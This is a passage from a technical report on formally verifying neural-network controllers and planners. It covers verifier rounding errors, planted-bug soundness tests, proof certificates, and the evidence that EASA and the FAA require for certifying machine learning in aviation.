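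A failure rate of 5% per run is also high. Conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 runs to give a finite bound at a failure probability of α. To reduce the total to 0.1% and split it equally among seven regions, engineers would need about 7,000 recorded runs through each region.

### Certifying the controller that follows a plan

Some robots use a large generative model to plan a whole path at once from a picture or a written instruction. These planners can have millions of parameters, far too many for closed-loop verification. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) shows that verification is difficult even with a planner of only 756 neurons. The computed reachable set grew without limit, although the simulated paths stayed within a bounded area.

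SaGe-MP does not verify the planner, which plays no part in the calculation once the path is fixed. A separate tracking controller, typically with two hidden layers of eight neurons, steers the vehicle along the path. Its inputs are the differences between the vehicle's current state and the next few points of the path. The verifier joins all the control steps, usually 100, into one computation and bounds the vehicle's state at each step using the same kind of linear bounds as CROWN.

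Before the vehicle is used, the method uses the planner to generate many paths and keeps those for which the bounds prove that the vehicle avoids every obstacle and reaches the goal. During use, the planner generates a new path, and the vehicle follows the most similar path in this library, so it only follows certified paths.

The guarantee is that the vehicle stays clear of the obstacles at each time step and ends in the goal region, for every starting state in a given set and every disturbance up to a given limit. The proof assumes that the equations of motion and the map of obstacles are correct and that the controller has the vehicle's exact state. It does not show that the planner interpreted its instructions correctly. If the planner proposes a path to the wrong place, a library built for that place may contain a certified path there.

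Nath and colleagues compared the certified paths with the planners' own paths on simulated vehicles. For a drone moving in two dimensions, a diffusion planner (one that turns random noise into a path step by step) produced 126 paths. The drone was safe on 78.5% of them without the tracking controller and on 94.4% with it. For a wheeled vehicle, the planner was a vision-language model, which reads pictures and text, and only 16% of its 50 paths were safe even with the controller. On the certified paths, every run in the vehicle model is safe. This improvement comes from discarding paths without a proof, not from improving the planner.

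Discarding paths could leave a vehicle that always does the same thing. Nath and colleagues prove that a larger library makes this less likely. If each draw from the planner has probability p of being close enough to a given safe path, then ln(1/α)/p draws will include such a path with probability at least 1 − α. If p and α are both 5%, that is 60 draws. The theorem assumes that there are no disturbances and that the verifier can certify every path close to the given one.

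Certification is too slow to do in flight. Certifying one five-second path for a drone with 12 state variables took 36 minutes. Checking stored results against new obstacles takes about 0.12 seconds for a grid of certified paths. In two demonstrations, a real wheeled robot following paths from the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed inside the computed sets.

### Where each method approximates the system

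| Method | What it approximates | What it proves | What would invalidate the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator in place of the camera | The camera, with a trained network | The loop is safe for every image the generator can draw | A real image that the generator cannot draw |
| Conformal bounds by region | The combined error of the camera and perception network, with a statistical bound | The state stays within the computed sets with a chosen probability | Runs from a different distribution |
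| Certified tracking | The vehicle's motion, with equations and a limit on disturbances | The vehicle follows a stored path safely | A wrong map, state estimate or disturbance limit |

The methods also differ in what engineers must redo after a change. A generator trained on one runway needs new images for another, and if the steering network changes, engineers must repeat the proof. With conformal bounds, even a change to the controller requires new sample runs, because it changes which states the vehicle visits and so which errors occur. Certified tracking is least affected by a new planner, because its stored proofs concern the paths and the controller and so remain valid. However, the library may contain few paths that resemble the new planner's.

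In principle, engineers could combine the last two methods. Certified tracking assumes that the controller receives the vehicle's exact state, and conformal bounds could give a limit on the error when that state is estimated from camera images. The verifier would then have to allow for any error up to this limit at every step, which would enlarge the computed sets and leave fewer paths that it can certify. The guarantee would also become probabilistic, and would hold only while the cameras work in conditions like those of the recorded runs.

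## Can the verifier itself be wrong?

A sound method can still produce a false proof, because the verifier and the program that runs the network both round their numbers, each in its own way, and either may contain bugs.

### Rounding in the verifier

Most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about seven for a 32-bit number. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻¹³ (about 0.00012) apart, and the computer normally rounds each result to the nearest of these.

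Suppose a verifier checks that a score is at most 1,500, a limit like the one in φ1. The score is the sum of two terms, which reach their maxima of 1,499 and 1.00003 at the same input, so the highest score is 1,500.00003 and the property is false. But the verifier rounds the sum of the two upper bounds to 1,500 and reports that the property is proved.

Katz and colleagues chose floating-point arithmetic for Reluplex because it is fast. As a safeguard, the solver periodically measured its accumulated error and, if the error was too large, recomputed its equations from the original ones. This makes a false proof less likely but does not guarantee soundness.

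A verifier is floating-point sound if its bounds stay valid despite its own rounding errors. Verifiers usually achieve this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example, the upper bound becomes 1,500.00012, which is above the limit, so the verifier no longer reports the property as proved. Rounding this way makes the bounds slightly wider at every step, so a property that holds by a very small margin may become impossible to prove.

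Sound rounding can also slow a verifier, because fast GPU libraries for matrix arithmetic generally don't let a program choose the direction of rounding. PyRAT's developers, quoted by Ladner and colleagues, promise floating-point soundness only on CPUs. PyRAT came third in 2025 on a machine without a GPU and third again in 2026 on a machine with one, but the promise doesn't cover any bounds it computed on the GPU. Neither result measures how much sound rounding slows a verifier, since the tools differ in many other ways.

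### Rounding in the deployed network

An aircraft computer that runs the network in 32-bit arithmetic would also round 1,500.00003 to 1,500. The false proof about the exact network would then happen to be true of the program in use. The opposite can happen too. The sum

1,500 + 0.00007 − 0.00005 − 0.00002

is exactly 1,500, but a computer that works from left to right and rounds to 32 bits after each step gets about 1,500.00012. A correct proof that the score never exceeds 1,500 would then be false of the program.

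The order of addition also affects the result. Adding 1,500 + 0.00005 + 0.00005 from left to right gives 1,500, but adding the two small terms first gives 1,500.00012. Different processors and compilers add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network can violate a limit on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues first noticed this with counterexamples in the 2025 competition, so they scored the competition under two rules.

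Numerical errors can undermine published guarantees. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Jia and Rinard, who showed that an attacker can exploit these errors to refute robustness claims.

The network may also change before it reaches the verifier. Developers usually train it in one program, such as PyTorch, and export it to a standard file format that the verifier reads. George and colleagues list ways the exported network can differ from the original. An export tool that records a single run can miss a branch that the run did not take, and two programs may pad the edges of an image differently. A correct proof about the exported network may then not hold for the original.

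Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property, such as a limit of 1,499.9 instead of 1,500. They can choose the margin using a standard result in numerical analysis, which says that the rounding error in a weighted sum of n terms is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For a node with 50 inputs, this is about three millionths of that sum. Later layers can amplify the error, so the verifier has to carry it through the network like any other uncertainty. If the original property holds by less than the margin, the stronger one is false and can't be proved.

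### What the competition's error counts show

The table shows Kaulen and colleagues' error counts under the strict rule and the tolerant one, which allows a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶. It omits SobolBox, which isn't designed to be sound.

| Tool | Incorrect results, strict | Incorrect results, tolerant | "Safe" answers credited, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 |
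| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 |

The number of credited counterexamples was the same under both rules. All the additional errors were "safe" answers that lost their credit: 12 for NeuralSAT, 18 for CORA, 19 for NNV and 2 for PyRAT.

These answers were not necessarily wrong. Suppose a network's highest score is 1,499.9999995 and the limit is 1,500. The property is true, but under the tolerant rule the input with the highest score counts as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proves the property loses 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a tolerance changes the question, so two contradictory answers can both be right. PyRAT's two errors may be of this kind. NNV's 19 more likely come from its conformal mode.

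A count of zero errors does not show that a tool is sound either, because a false proof counts as an error only if another tool finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than any other tool in 2025, so the other tools were less likely to expose its mistakes than it was to expose theirs.

The organisers changed the rule in 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed region, and a fixed version of a reference program computes the output on an ordinary processor. If the output breaks the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid and overrides other tools' "safe" answers. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of breaking the property, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but the others lose no points. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes the results repeatable but does not settle the borderline cases,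 because the reference program rounds too.

Under the new rule, Agate had 955 incorrect results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. PyRAT and Vibecheck, the tool written with Claude Code, had none. These totals combine false proofs with unusable counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them.

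### Planting counterexamples to find bugs

Comparing tools' results is a poor way to catch errors on hard problems, because often only one tool returns an answer. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No tool had found a counterexample to any of the properties, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoid the problem by training networks with faults in known places. They choose a random point near the edge of an allowed input region and train the network to give a wrong answer there by only a small margin. Throughout training, they also attack the network and teach it to answer correctly wherever an attack succeeds. They then run much stronger attacks and keep only the planted counterexamples that these fail to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.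 On the two networks they examined more closely, a change of less than 0.001 in each input was typically enough to restore the right answer.

A verifier that reports a proof for a region with a planted fault must be wrong. Zhou, Shen and colleagues also included regions without planted faults, so that developers could not assume every property was false. In the competition's version of the benchmark, every property is false, which makes scoring easy but lets developers make that assumption.

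The tests exposed errors in three of the four verifiers tried. On two networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported all ten false properties as proved when they split on ReLUs. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean, then moves the window along by a fixed step. The code assumed the step always equaled the window's width and silently computed wrong bounds when it did not. The error was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use, so agreement between them was no evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

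The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false properties as proved, 19 of them on vision transformers and ten on a network with a curved activation function. Its developers suspect the errors come from its connection to an external optimiser but have not found the exact cause. The 2024 version and PyRAT made no such errors, but neither could run the transformers.

In testing, no verifier gave a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks, the type used for ACAS Xu. This is reassuring, but testing can miss a bug that appears only with a particular combination of layers or weights.

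### A certificate for one infeasible case

A verifier can make its own reliability matter less by producing a certificate, a record that lets a simpler program check the proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. They illustrate them with a network that has two inputs and two ReLUs in sequence:

b1 = x1 − x2, f1 = max(0, b1), b2 = −2·f1, f2 = max(0, b2), y = f2.

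The first input lies between 2 and 3 and the second between −1 and 1. The verifier has to prove that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. It splits on both ReLUs, which leaves three cases to rule out.

- **First ReLU inactive.** Here b1 is at most 0. But b1 = x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so no input fits this case.
- **First active, second inactive.** Here f2 = 0, so y cannot be 0.25 or more.
- **Both active.** Here f1 = b1 and b2 is at least 0, and the contradiction requires several equations.

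For the third case, the verifier records one multiplier for each equation it used:

| Equation, with everything on one side | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | −2 |
| −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 | 1 |
| b1 − f1 = 0 | −2 |

The checker multiplies and adds the equations. The terms in b1 and f1 cancel, which leaves

−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0.

The left side is largest when x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and b2 = 0, where it equals −2. It can never be 0, so no input fits this case either. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

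The full certificate is a tree of case splits with a contradiction at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that every split covers both states of a ReLU, then checks each contradiction by multiplication and addition. This requires no search and doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

### How large and how costly the proofs are

Isac, Barrett and colleagues checked four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou reported proofs for 113 of the 180 queries. The certificates for those proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends in total, or about 13,000 per proof. Recording the certificates increased running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search.

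The 5.7% understates the full overhead, because Isac, Barrett and colleagues had to switch off the bound-tightening methods in Marabou that could not yet produce certificates. Marabou simplified each problem before it began recording the proof, so checking the certificates would not reveal an error in the simplification.

The checker rejected 77 branch ends, or about one in 19,000. A single bad branch makes a proof incomplete, so these failures left 16 of the 113 queries without a complete proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues passed the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose solver, which confirmed each result in under 20 seconds. Marabou's conclusions had been right in those cases, although its recorded reasons were wrong. This suggests it is practical to use a fast verifier for most branches and a slower, more reliable solver to repair the few that fail.

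Certificates can still become very large. No known method produces a short proof for every true property, and finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for shortening certificates by removing steps that the proof does not need. During its search, a verifier derives many bounds on individual neurons and stores a justification for each. The method starts from the contradiction at the end of a branch, traces back to every derived bound it depends on, directly or indirectly, and deletes the rest. In the paper's small example, the contradiction depends on only one of the two derived bounds. A further step looks for derived bounds that the proof uses but could do without.

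Across several benchmarks, the best version made proofs 37 to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30 to 88%, but added 7 to 20% to the verifier's running time. It also reduced the verifier's memory use by deleting unneeded steps as each branch closed.

Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who develop NeuralSAT, have also published work on generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

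### Certificates for merged networks

Merging neurons into a smaller network should also shorten the proof, but the checker then needs evidence that a property proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* therefore proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that the smaller network has the property, and the second shows that the original must then have it too.

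In the paper's example, three hidden neurons have outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Over the allowed inputs, the first two always output 0 and the third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11, so together they add between −0.55 and −0.45 to the network's output. The smaller network replaces all three with an unknown amount from this interval. To check the second part of the proof, a program recomputes the interval from the weights and the neurons' ranges, which takes only a few multiplications.

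Marabou can prove the first part by treating the unknown amount as an additional input. To save time, any fast verifier can first search for a smaller network on which the property holds, and Marabou produces a certificate only after this search succeeds. The paper describes the method but includes no implementation, so the expected reduction in proof size is still untested.

### Checking the checker

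A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and its developers can prove statements about its code. Because exact arithmetic is slow, it has several modes that trade reliability against speed. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) continues this work with a data type for proof trees that rules out some malformed certificates from the start.

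The nearest thing to a machine-checked verifier in 2026 is TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in the proof checker Lean. Two of them, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, also lead the α,β-CROWN team. TorchLean computes interval bounds and linear bounds like those of CROWN, and it checks certificates from outside tools. A network written in TorchLean has a single definition for training, running and verification, so it needs no export step. That definition can work with exact numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so a user can state whether a theorem concerns the ideal network or its rounded version.

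Certificates in exact arithmetic protect against rounding errors and bugs in the verifier, but they do not cover rounding in the deployed network. TorchLean can represent that rounding, but for speed it can also run networks through GPU code written outside Lean, which George and colleagues do not claim to have verified. A theorem about 32-bit arithmetic therefore applies to a network on a GPU only if the GPU code follows the arithmetic rules the theorem assumes, including the order of additions.

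## What evidence do aviation regulators ask for?

A correct and independently checked proof helps an aircraft gain approval only if the regulator accepts it as evidence. At the end of 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were still working out what evidence to require for neural networks, and formal proof was one of several options.

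### How conventional software gets approved

Airborne software normally has to meet DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA that EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. It mainly governs how developers work. A PHM Society tutorial (2010) lists the main checks in the previous version: reviews of all requirements, design and code; tests based on the requirements; and structural tests that measure code coverage.

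Traceability means that every requirement is linked to the code that implements it, and every line of code to a requirement. A line that serves no requirement may do something nobody asked for. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run. If the tests for all the requirements never run a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

How strict the requirements are depends on the software level, which runs from A for the most critical functions to E for those with no effect on safety. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts when the aircraft is on the ground and slower than 60 knots, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and another pair only in whether it is slower than 60 knots.

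### Why a trained network does not fit

Training adjusts all the weights in an ACAS Xu network together to fit the data, so no group of weights implements a rule such as φ3. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, therefore calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks.

Code coverage fails as evidence for a neural network because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a network is a short series of multiplications and additions, and almost any input executes all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage. Coverage also cannot reveal a gap in the training data, which has the same effect as a missing requirement.

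Developers must therefore find another way to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. Cofer divides the problem into generalisation (inputs between the training points), stability (small changes around those points) and robustness (inputs near the edge of the operating domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system). "Stability" here is close to what verification researchers call local robustness.

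### One failure in a billion flight hours

For large aeroplanes, EASA and FAA guidance limits how often each failure may occur, based on its worst effect. A catastrophic failure, which normally means the loss of the aircraft, may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. This limit comes from a rough calculation based on past accidents. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. If an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures, each can occur at most once in a billion hours to keep the total at that rate.

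The last column below applies the zero-failure bound, with each hour treated as an independent trial.

| Worst effect | Usual software level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

Demonstrating the first limit by flying would take three billion hours, or more than 340 years with 1,000 aircraft constantly in the air, so nobody does it. Level A does not assign a failure rate to software. Engineers calculate the rate for the whole function from its hardware failures and rely on the development process to keep errors out of the software. That process depends on traceability and coverage, which give little assurance about a neural network.

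A computer can run a small network three billion times, but the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures is per flight hour, not per run. A network that runs once a second makes 3,600 runs per hour, so a bound of one failure in a billion runs still allows up to 3.6 failures per million flight hours, 3,600 times the limit. Showing by this method that the network meets the limit takes about 11 trillion runs. At the speed Webb and colleagues reached with their car network, those runs would take 54 hours, though the inputs would still have to match those met in service.

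The conversion can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose an aircraft has one dangerous encounter in 10,000 flight hours, and the network affects safety only during those encounters. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per encounter would meet the limit, and about 300,000 simulated encounters without a failure would support a claim of that rate. The claim depends on the estimated encounter rate and on how realistic the simulations are.

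### EASA's objectives

EASA wants to fill the gap with learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training process and the trained model. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, sets out numbered objectives, of which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe these:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Define performance measures and check them on independent data that reflect real operation |
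| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them |
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable generalisation bounds |
| LM-06 | Document every change between the trained and the deployed model, and show that it does not degrade behaviour |

LM-06 covers export and rounding problems that can make the network on the aircraft differ from the one that was verified. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. These bounds are usually statistical, but a Collins method that MathWorks presents proves them for networks with few inputs. It divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. The method assumes nothing about how often each input occurs, but the correct output must be known throughout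 each region, as it is when the network replaces a table or a slower algorithm.

The objectives leave the choice of method open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on which tools and methods to use. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods, among other methods. RTCA set a precedent in 2011 when it published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods for conventional software.

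In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", including in abnormal and edge cases. The domain determines which inputs a proof has to cover, and it is rarely a simple box with a separate range for each input. A low altitude and a high speed may each be normal but never occur together, so a verifier that checks every combination may find counterexamples that no flight can produce. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* proposes describing the domain as a convex hull, which current verifiers can handle directly.

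EASA also expects applicants to qualify an AI-based tool if they rely on its output without checking it independently. The same reasoning would favour verifiers that produce certificates.

### Where the rules stand

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list includes only the first proposal.

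EASA published a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and what EASA (2026) calls Level 3 AI, in which the human user may be remote or absent. These AI levels describe how people and machines divide the work, and are separate from software levels A to E. An unmanned aircraft that automatically followed a network's advisories would fall under Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely a remote pilot supervised it.

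The industry standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, comes from a joint committee that EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International set up in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) still described the standard as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish a supporting document and a report on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

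The FAA started from individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles instead of detailed objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues list seven, including keeping existing methods wherever they suffice, beginning with less critical functions, and approving only models that do not learn in service. Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones in a document called an Issue Paper.

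The table compares the three approaches. The middle column follows the outline of the standard that Cofer presented in 2023, which the committee may have changed since.

| Evidence | EASA | ARP6983/ED-324 | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | A possible means of compliance | Outline names no method for showing the absence of unintended behaviour | Agreed case by case |
| Statistics | Independent test data and generalisation bounds | Complete, representative data and a performance target | Test results, in the first agreed case |
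| Operating domain | Applicant declares its limits | Developers derive it from the requirements and use it to select data | Applicant describes it, in the first agreed case |
| Monitoring | Applicant explains how to detect falling performance and changes in the data | Outline has no step for it | Early approvals cover only models that stay fixed in service |

### The bearing network in ForMuLA

In *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a joint report of April 2023, EASA and Collins tested formal methods against the learning assurance objectives. Their example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's summary, ground crews use the estimate for maintenance, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

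The network reads measurements of a bearing's condition over a period of time. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned two of its requirements into properties that a verifier can check:

- **Stability**, or local robustness: small changes in the measurements must not change the estimate much. In the competition version of the problem, which Ladner and colleagues describe under the name robustness, between 2 and 16 inputs may change, by 5 to 40%.
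- **Monotonicity**: a bearing that shows more wear must not appear to have a longer life. The competition version shifts the measurements by 5 to 20%.

Suppose the network estimates 200 hours for one recorded series of measurements. A verifier can check that the estimate never exceeds 200 hours when the wear readings are raised by up to 10%. This is weaker than full monotonicity, because an estimate that fell to 150 hours and then rose to 180 as wear increased would still pass.

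In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) checked such properties in two steps, computing bounds by abstraction and searching for counterexamples by simulation.

The requirements apply to every series of measurements the network may receive, but the proofs cover only neighbourhoods of points in the test data. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues chose these points as a representative set and left bounding the error from checking only their neighbourhoods to future work. Without that bound, even a proof at every test point would not establish stability or monotonicity for a bearing whose measurements lie outside all the neighbourhoods.

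According to EASA, the demonstrations provided evidence for objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and statistical methods supported the checks on data quality. EASA also concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks. MLEAP, a research project EASA launched in May 2022, used the ForMuLA results in its own work. One of its three test cases was collision avoidance with ACAS Xu.

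### Monitoring a network in flight

Engineers can also let a conventional program overrule the network. Cofer describes a collision avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a backup planner each proposed a route. A monitor predicted where both aircraft would go and chose between the two routes. The tests included a deliberately defective network.

In this arrangement, the monitor must detect a bad plan while the backup still has a safe option, but nobody has to prove that the network is always right. Verification can show where a monitor is needed. Cofer reports a separate analysis in which Marabou confirmed that a Boeing network always turned away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction. The analysis also showed that the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

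### What regulators have accepted so far

The clearest case is a small level D network that Collins built to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then agreed in an Issue Paper on how this evidence could satisfy its rules. The agreement covers the method of compliance and does not approve the network for installation on an aircraft. The hardest question is unintended behaviour, and Cofer notes that level D checks involve nothing related to it.

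At first, EASA will not accept applications with machine learning parts at level A or B, and a network cannot get a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but neither their comparison nor EASA's September 2026 account includes a network approved for a level A or B function.

As a different starting point, Cofer proposed in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify up to level A if developers used formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing to justify the claim that the networks had no unintended behaviour. This category includes the ACAS Xu networks but not networks that read images.

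The FAA is funding research on the harder cases. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) develop a safety argument for a level A system that uses AI to align an aircraft with a runway. They organise it around "overarching properties" instead of a fixed list of development steps. The applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else the system does is harmless. To support the third claim, the applicant needs evidence about unintended behaviour, which coverage cannot supply for a network.
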